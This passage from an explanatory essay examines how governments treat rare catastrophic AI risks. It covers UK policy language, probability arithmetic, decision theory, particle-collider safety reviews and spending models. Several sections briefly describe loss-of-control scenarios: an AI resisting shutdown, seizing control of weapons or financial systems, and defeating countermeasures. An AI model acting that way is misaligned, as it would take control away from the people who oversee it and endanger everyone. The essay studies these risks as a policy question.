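# High impact but low probability: how policymakers treat rare catastrophic risks from AI, and what nuclear-style safeguards would do about them

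## What it means to call an AI risk high impact but low probability

A high-impact, low-probability (HILP) risk is one that people judge unlikely to occur in a given period but very destructive if it does. Governments use the category for hazards such as severe space weather or a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier. More recently, officials and scientists have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The outcomes they consider range from mass death, if someone uses AI to build a weapon, to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain control. Because nuclear technology also carries a risk of rare but enormously damaging events, proposals for managing AI risks often borrow from nuclear institutions.

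### Probability, severity and expected loss

Risk analysts describe a risk by the probability of an event and the severity of the harm it would cause. A large asteroid impact, for example, is improbable but would be devastating. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected loss. If an accident that would kill 10,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected loss is ten deaths.

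Even a tiny probability yields a large expected loss if the outcome is severe enough. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), written after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of human extinction from AI by 0.1%, Gowers wrote, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, a thousandth of the people now alive. This is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the probability started at 1% and mathematicians reduced it by a thousandth of its value, the expected saving would be about 80,000 lives. Gowers did not need to know the total probability to do the calculation, and admitted to not knowing how worried to be.

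Often nobody can estimate the probability with any confidence. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. A casino knows the exact odds at roulette, but historians and generals would not even agree on how to calculate the odds of a war between two given countries in the next fifty years.

Past experience can also mislead because some harms have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed perhaps a hundred times as many people as an ordinary flu season does today. If disasters ten times as deadly are exactly ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount to the expected loss, and a large share of the total comes from disasters larger than any yet seen.

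### The phrase in British government

In autumn 2010 John Beddington, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, convened a panel of outside experts to ask how ministers could avoid "strategic surprises" from high impact, low probability (HILP) risks. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned the work. The panel met three times over nine months, and its discussions led to the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012). The review's eleven recommendations included using external experts more widely, detecting early signs better, and studying near misses, in which a significant risk almost materialises.

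The panel treated impact and likelihood as separate questions that need different kinds of analysis. It gave the example of a wallet, whose owner can easily list the consequences of a theft but would struggle to put a number on the chance of it happening. The panel also described how experts come to underrate unlikely events. People dismiss an improbable idea partly because their colleagues consider it improbable, and academic scientists, trained to avoid false alarms, worry less about missing something real. The review appeared soon after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, whose magnitude seismologists had not thought possible on that segment of the fault.

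The label affected how the government planned for a risk. Each year, departments proposed civil emergency scenarios for the National Risk Assessment, and officials placed them on a grid of likelihood and impact. Scenarios with high impact and high probability required specific planning. For those with high impact and low probability, the Government Office for Science described a "more proportionate approach" that relied on existing resources, with ministers asked to judge each case. Officials left out any scenario they deemed extremely unlikely, so a judgement about probability could determine whether anyone prepared for an event, however bad it would be. The public version of the grid omitted numbers to avoid a false sense of accuracy, so outsiders who doubted a scenario's position had no figure to dispute.

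Others soon extended the category to include human extinction. *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), published in the chief scientific adviser's annual report, urged policymakers to consider "low-probability, high-impact risks" that could cause premature human extinction. The government's 2021 Integrated Review, a statement of security and foreign policy, referred to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) quotes that wording and asks how the government would build extreme risks into its coming AI strategy. A House of Lords committee found weaknesses in the country's preparedness for HILP risks, according to the Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

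### How officials applied it to AI

The fullest official use of the idea for AI is in the UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published in October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. The report, which is marked as not being a statement of government policy, draws on government scientists' consultations with more than 50 experts between April and September that year. It defines an existential risk as one of human extinction or societal collapse, and finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose one. It adds that many experts thought the likelihood very low and saw few plausible routes to such an outcome.

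Part of the case for a low probability was that several things would have to go wrong. An AI system would have to gain some control over systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or finance, and then manipulate them while defeating every countermeasure. All of these conditions being met is less likely than any one of them, but how much less depends on whether they are independent. They may not be, since a system capable enough to seize control of critical infrastructure might well be capable enough to resist shutdown too. The Government Office for Science also listed a route that requires no seizure of control, in which people gradually hand critical systems to AI until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand.

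The experts whom the office consulted were also deeply uncertain. Asked when AI might match people across most cognitive tasks, they gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some answered never. The UK government's companion discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, acknowledges that some experts believed others were overstating the risks. An online digest, *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, reproduces a passage from the paper in which "many experts" think loss of control is very unlikely, while many others regard it as a real possibility. The passage gives no number for either group.

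The wording of the probability also varied. The experts' view was "highly unlikely" in the October paper's executive summary and "very low likelihood" in its body. The government's own summary used only "unlikely", as quoted in The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, which also reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told people they need not lose sleep over the risk. The differences matter because the October paper ends with a scale that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into numbers, on which a "remote chance" is 0–5%, "highly unlikely" is 10–20% and "unlikely" is 25–35%. The Government Office for Science did not state that its own wording followed the scale, and presumably no official meant to report a one-in-three chance of extinction or collapse. But applying the scale to these words gives a far larger risk than "low probability" suggests,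 and readers who ignore it have no number to use.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release's headline puts the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the statement compares only the priority these risks should receive. It gives no probability or time period, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

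The statement and the October paper are therefore compatible. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority, because the expected loss depends on severity as well as probability. Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the statement, and the government scientists later thanked them for their help with the paper, but cautioned that it did not necessarily reflect any individual's views.

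British ministers have since sounded more alarmed. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the risks had grown, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. By December he had suggested he was personally worried about human extinction, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs of warnings that AI could advance beyond human control, according to Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

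### Why "low" needs a period and a unit

Someone who calls an AI risk high impact but low probability is claiming both that it would do great harm and that it is unlikely to happen. Either claim can be wrong while the other is right, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other. For example, a detailed account of how an engineered pandemic would spread shows how many people might die, but not how likely anyone is to start one.

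The claim about chance is incomplete until the speaker gives a period. Take an event with a probability of 0.1% per year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.999, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one occurrence is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

An annual chance of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. The table compares these results with those for an annual chance ten times as high.

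| Period | At 0.1% per year | At 1% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 63.4% |

A minister planning for the next five years and a parent thinking of a child's lifetime could accept the same annual figure and reasonably disagree about whether it is low. Some forecasters state a period. A departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is just over 1% a year.

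The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for a technology that changes from month to month. If the annual chance began at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, the ten-year total would be about 5.4%, compared with about 1% if it stayed constant. The annual chance could also fall if developers learned to control their systems or governments restricted them. An annual figure for AI therefore applies to a particular year, and extending it over a century requires assumptions about how the technology and its controls will develop.

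The unit in which a probability is stated matters as much as the period it covers. The Blackett Review gives an aviation example based on unpublished work with a major airline's flight records. Aircraft sometimes touch down unusually far along the runway at Heathrow. Pilots normally manage this, but the records showed a fat tail, and a very deep landing combined with brake failure in heavy rain could send a jumbo jet onto the M25 motorway. Heathrow handles more than 230,000 landings a year, according to the Government Office for Science. If, for illustration, the fatal combination had a one-in-a-million chance per landing, the chance of such a crash would be about one in five every year.

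The probability of an AI catastrophe might be given for one training run, one released model, one company or the whole world, and a probability that seems acceptably low for one model may seem too high once hundreds are in use. The event also needs a definition, because extinction, societal collapse and an attack that kills a thousand people have very different probabilities. Lawmakers who regulate "catastrophic risk" set their own thresholds for what counts.

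### Two meanings of "nuclear-style safeguards"

In everyday English a safeguard is any protective measure, so people who ask for nuclear-style safeguards on AI often mean nuclear safety measures that make accidents less likely or less harmful, such as backup cooling, containment buildings and operating licences. Specialists use "nuclear safeguards" more narrowly, for inspection and accounting that detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A country can run its reactors safely while secretly sending plutonium to a weapons programme. International inspection of Japan's nuclear material did not prevent the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

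The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, works on both nuclear safety and safeguards. In safety, it publishes standards and sends review teams to countries that invite them, while national regulators license the plants and enforce the rules. In safeguards, agreements with states give it legal powers to inspect facilities and check whether the nuclear material each state declares matches what IAEA inspectors find.

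Public comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often don't specify which kind of protection the speaker wants. Yvette Cooper, as UK foreign secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). The bombing of Hiroshima was a deliberate attack by a state using its own weapon, not a reactor accident or a diversion of civilian nuclear material.

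An AI safety rule might require a developer to show, before releasing a model, that operators can reliably shut it down. A rule modelled on nuclear safeguards would instead let inspectors check whether a company or state was secretly using more compute (the chips and processing that train and run AI systems) than an agreement allowed.

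## Decision rules for small chances of very large losses

Suppose a government's advisers estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that some event will kill 100 million people in the next ten years, and the government could eliminate the danger for $100 billion. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding whether to pay. Most of the rules favour paying in this case, but they lead to different decisions when the probability is much smaller, the possible loss has no clear limit, or nobody trusts the numbers.

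### Expected loss and Price's lower bar

The expected loss here is 100,000 lives, so the government would pay $1 million for each life it expects to save. Whether that is good value depends on what it spends to prevent a death elsewhere, a figure economists often derive from people's willingness to pay for small reductions in their own risk. If that figure is $2 million, the spending is worthwhile as long as the probability is above 1 in 2,000. Under this rule, even the smallest probability counts, but the amount worth paying falls in proportion to it.

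In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) defended calculating expected deaths, which some people find artificial because by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Kent assumed that communities are averse to risk and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. It follows that a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 million deaths is at least as bad as 100,000 certain deaths. A government that would never approve a project sure to kill 100,000 people should therefore not accept the gamble for the same benefit. Both assumptions concern what a community ought to value, and someone who rejects either can reject the conclusion.

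The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, was more concerned with which risks deserve attention. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is so much worse. Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the editors would have needed to be very certain to dismiss this concern, and that they could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

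Price suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The 1-in-1,000 risk is 10,000 times higher. Even the aviation figure is probably too lenient, because a crash kills hundreds of people rather than billions. If each accident killed 200 people, the expected loss would be 0.00002 deaths per flight. An event that kills 100 million people would have the same expected loss if its probability were 1 in 5 trillion.

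Price's principle does not settle how much to spend. A risk can be well worth investigating even if the only available remedy costs too much.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The advisers in the running case know how many people the event would kill, but real advisers often would not. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no upper limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

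The model compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption *C* about two centuries from now, after climate damage. *Y* is the natural logarithm of *C*, so a more negative *Y* means a worse disaster. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich people. Weitzman valued the extra unit at *C*^(−η), which equals *e*^(−η*Y*), where η measures aversion to risk. The average of this value over all possible futures is how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit later.

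If *Y* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and analysts know its spread, the average is finite. But they have to estimate the spread from limited observations. Once they account for every spread the data allow, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. The probability of very bad outcomes then falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average becomes infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite for any finite amount of data.

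The table illustrates this with η = 2 and a probability that falls as the tenth power of *x*, where *x* is the drop in the logarithm of consumption.

| *x* | Consumption left, as a share of today's | Relative probability | Value of an extra unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 10 million | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 10 billion | 490 million | 0.05 |
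| 20 | 0.0000002% | 1 in 10 trillion | 240 quadrillion | 23,000 |

An analyst who stopped at *x* = 5 would conclude that the tail hardly matters. By *x* = 20 the tail outweighs everything else, but consumption would have fallen too low for people to survive long before that point. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, which makes the average finite, but argued that this does not solve the problem because the answer then depends on where the floor is. If the probability falls as the third power of *x* instead of the tenth, the product is about 100 with a floor at 1% of today's consumption and about 3,000 with a floor at 0.1%. Weitzman derived the floor from the value people place on survival. A value of 100 times annual consumption per head gives roughly the 1% floor and 1,000 times gives the 0.1% floor, but nobody knows which value to use for a whole civilisation.

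In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus replied that fat tails alone do not produce the result. In his simplified version, the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk. He also objected to a consequence of assuming that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much, but under this assumption the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 followed by a million zeros.

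Nordhaus then looked for the fat tail in data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were common, especially in poor countries, but the largest were too rare to make the expected loss infinite unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but no such help would be available after a global collapse. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future.

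Nordhaus's most useful point for a government may be that no particular policy follows from the theorem. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss. Nordhaus still thought tail events deserved careful attention, and included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic examples.

In the running case, uncertainty about the death toll raises the expected loss but does not make it infinite. Suppose the event might also kill a billion people, with a tenth of the original probability, or all eight billion, with an eightieth. Each possibility adds another 100,000 expected deaths, for a total of 300,000. The sum stops there because the death toll cannot exceed the world's population. To go further, the government would have to count future generations or treat extinction as infinitely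 bad.

### Precaution, maximin and the one percent doctrine

Maximin is a rule for people who do not trust probabilities at all. They choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 100 million deaths without the spending and a wasted $100 billion with it. People following maximin would therefore pay, and would still do so if the price were $10 trillion or the probability one in a trillion, as long as losing the money was less bad than losing the lives.

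The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require action against a possible harm even without proof that it will occur. He mainly objects that precautions carry risks too. Suppose the $100 billion measure is a long ban on some kinds of AI research, and the ban has a 1-in-500 chance of delaying a vaccine that would have saved 100 million people. Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The expected loss is 200,000 lives with the ban and 100,000 without it, so a government that considered only the danger from AI would increase the expected loss of life.

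In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take low-probability catastrophes seriously in proportion to their expected loss and may pay something extra as insurance against them. He allowed maximin when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives, and avoiding it does not cost too much. A government that accepts the 1-in-1,000 figure does not need maximin. If its advisers cannot agree on any figure, it has a better reason to use maximin, but it would still have to check whether the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe.

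The "one percent doctrine" treats a low probability as if it were a high one. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain.

A 1% chance of losing 100 million lives is an expected loss of one million lives, which is worth $2 trillion to prevent at $2 million per life. Treating the loss as certain would justify spending $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A government facing a hundred unrelated threats of this kind would respond to all of them at full force, though on average only one would be real. If the response were a war, it would kill people whether or not the threat existed. The doctrine also gives no guidance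 on a risk of 0.9%, or on the 0.1% risk in the running case. Price's principle avoids these problems because it lowers the threshold for considering a risk without overstating the risk.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Expected-loss reasoning has its own difficulty, which is that a large enough outcome can dominate a decision even when it is almost certain not to happen. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this with a promised gain. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but he eventually hands over the wallet. The mugger can always promise more, and unless Pascal's doubts grow as fast as the promises, the expected gain will at some point exceed the value of the wallet's contents.

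Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that this reasoning is correct, and that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than a modest certain gain. Most people find that hard to accept. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and gave a personal threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old would die within a day, which Buffon thought nobody worried about.

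A threshold is awkward to apply because people can divide a risk in different ways. Spread evenly over ten years, the 1-in-1,000 risk is about 1 in 3.7 million per day. Someone who ignored each day's risk because it fell below Buffon's threshold would ignore the whole decade's risk, which is ten times the threshold. Any sensible version of the rule therefore has to apply to the total risk that a decision affects.

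Other philosophers have shown that rejecting fanaticism has problems of its own. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagined a person with a guaranteed extra year of life who can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange looks attractive, but after 10,000 of them the person has only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of living any longer. Someone who stops along the way turns down a tenfold gain to avoid a very small extra risk. The only other way to avoid this outcome is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argued that those who reject fanaticism face consequences even stranger than fanaticism. For example, their choices may have to depend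 on events in distant times and places that they cannot affect.

A government does not need to settle this debate before acting on a risk of 1% or 0.1%. A 0.1% risk is ten times Buffon's threshold and two trillion times Monton's, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. Price made the same reply about AI, for which experts propose probabilities that are "very far from tiny". Engineers and scientists can also examine an AI system and argue about what it might do, whereas the mugger offers no evidence.

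In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to check whether the risk from AI could be tiny. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that make them harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and they conclude that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. Their framework does allow a fairly low estimate. Someone who is 90% confident that each would work if the earlier ones failed arrives at a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction, which is Buffon's threshold. Reaching Monton's threshold would take about 99.985% confidence in each.

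The problem of tiny probabilities returns when people count future generations. Kent estimated, very roughly, that destroying the Earth today would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming a population of ten billion, hundred-year lifespans and another billion years of habitability. On that estimate, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected 100,000 lives, as many as removing the entire risk in the running case. A government that accepted this would have to value a measure that almost certainly achieves nothing as highly as one that removes that entire risk. It can avoid the problem by counting only present lives when it justifies the $100 billion.

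### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The rules described so far assume that the probability is known. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that when scientists calculate the risk of a disaster, their figure is the probability of the disaster assuming that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument might rest on a false theory, an inadequate model or an arithmetical mistake.

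Let *X* be the disaster. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so there are two ways for *X* to happen. The probability that the argument is sound and *X* happens is P(X | sound) × P(sound), where the vertical bar means "if". The probability that it is flawed and *X* happens is P(X | flawed) × P(flawed). Adding them gives the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

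Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. That is not yet enough to work out the overall risk, which also depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for this as well:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The next table shows how much this result depends on the last assumption.

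| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cited research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

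When the estimated probability is moderate, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything, since nobody can completely exclude a flaw in the argument that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, which leaves no reason to prefer either.

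The formula makes less difference to the 1-in-1,000 risk in the running case. If the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is also 1 in 1,000, the overall figure would only double even if a flaw meant certain disaster. But arguments about AI are far less secure than calculations in physics. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reasoning behind a 0.1% estimate is flawed, and that the risk would then be 5%. The overall probability is about 1.1%, eleven times the original estimate. If a flaw instead meant that the true risk was zero, the overall figure would fall only slightly, to 0.08%.

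### The particle-collider reviews

Physicists faced this problem before they switched on two large particle colliders. At one of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the worry was that collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Theorists had good reasons to think this impossible. As a further check, two groups used evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe. The Moon has survived billions of years of these collisions, and astronomers do not see stars being destroyed at any significant rate, so collisions that produce dangerous strangelets must be rare or impossible.

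Kent multiplied the groups' upper bounds by the world's population. One group's main bound, 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life, allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the other group, Busza and colleagues, allowed up to 60,000. In an earlier version of their paper, they had said that a bound ten times weaker left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it. Kent stressed that the evidence merely could not rule these figures out, and that the true risk might well be zero. But the evidence from cosmic rays alone was not enough to call the experiment safe. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculated that a consistent policy would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be far below one in 10¹⁵.

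Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised another problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They tried to correct for this using the date of the Earth's formation, and estimated the annual risk from accelerators at below one in a trillion. Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the correction contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does not depend on when it formed, so the formation date provides no information about the rate. The dispute did not show that RHIC was dangerous, but it did show that able physicists can make mistakes in arguments of this kind and take years to find them.

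The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, raised fears that it would create microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an analysis of the legal disputes over the collider, a 2003 safety report had relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once. Physicists broadly accept the theory but had never directly observed the effect. John Ellis, Giudice and colleagues still expected evaporation in their 2008 update for CERN, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, but added evidence that does not depend on it. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

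The comparison is imperfect because particles created by cosmic rays fly off at high speed, while some created in the LHC could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The review therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black holes and have survived. It concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC".

Adding separate arguments is the right response to the possibility of error. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But the arguments have to be independent, and Kent had already warned that the cosmic-ray bounds at RHIC relied on some of the same theory as the case they were meant to support.

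Ord and colleagues thought the review thorough but insufficient. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis spoke of a probability below one in 10⁴⁰. A number that small reflects confidence in the theory, since the chance that the theory or its application is wrong must be vastly greater. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but that was overwhelmingly likely whether the risk was one in 10⁴⁰ or one in a million.

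Scientists assessing frontier AI have no evidence comparable to cosmic rays, because nothing like frontier AI has already occurred billions of times in nature. They are also less likely to agree on a theory that rules out disaster. Kent's advice on procedure is easier to apply to AI. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that they include experts who have no stake in whether it goes ahead.

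## How much prevention is worth to one country and to all countries

A government has to put a price on reducing risk before it can compare a small chance of mass death with the cost of preventing it. Many governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one expected life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

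Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and how much shoppers spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. American officials use such figures routinely. Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, according to Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*.

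Suppose a country of 100 million people faces a 0.1% chance of losing everyone in the next ten years. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, as in the earlier example of the $100 billion measure, so at the American VSL the most the country should pay to remove the risk is:

100,000 × $14.2 million = $1.42 trillion

That is $14,200 per person, or $1,420 a year for ten years. A poorer country with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $2 million could justify spending $200 billion.

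The formula becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Economists usually measure the VSL from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and people cannot pay proportionally more to avoid much larger risks. For a 10% risk, the formula implies that each person would pay $1.42 million, which most people do not have.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They applied that analysis to American lives and left out future generations, because they wanted an argument that would also persuade voters who care little about future generations.

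The calculation begins with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. This is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.85% per decade.

Shulman and Thornley then listed measures for the United States to fund, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimated the cost at under $400 billion over ten years, and assumed that the measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because fewer than 9 billion people are alive, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans,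 that saves an expected 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at a VSL of $7 million. They discounted this value by 7% a year because the benefits might come ten years after the costs. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

The final calculation depends on the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, not on Ord's 17%. The measures would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley defended their assumption by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit everything known about ours. They judged that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. They thought a cut of 0.5 points was more realistic, but both figures are judgements, not based on data.

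AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and almost all the rest is for preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley have firmer evidence on pandemics, since COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and a modest reduction in the chance of a repeat would pay for the measures. There is no comparable evidence for AI, but on their other assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 65,000.

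The argument supports spending only up to what living citizens would pay for their own safety. It does not justify severe sacrifices for a minuscule reduction in the chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think voters in a democracy would reject such sacrifices. They apply the same limit to refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, so a government should build them only if its citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. Contributions averaging $5 a year per American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

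### Jones's model of spending on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considered AI alone. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of the decade. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that half. If *x* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

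0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ˣ

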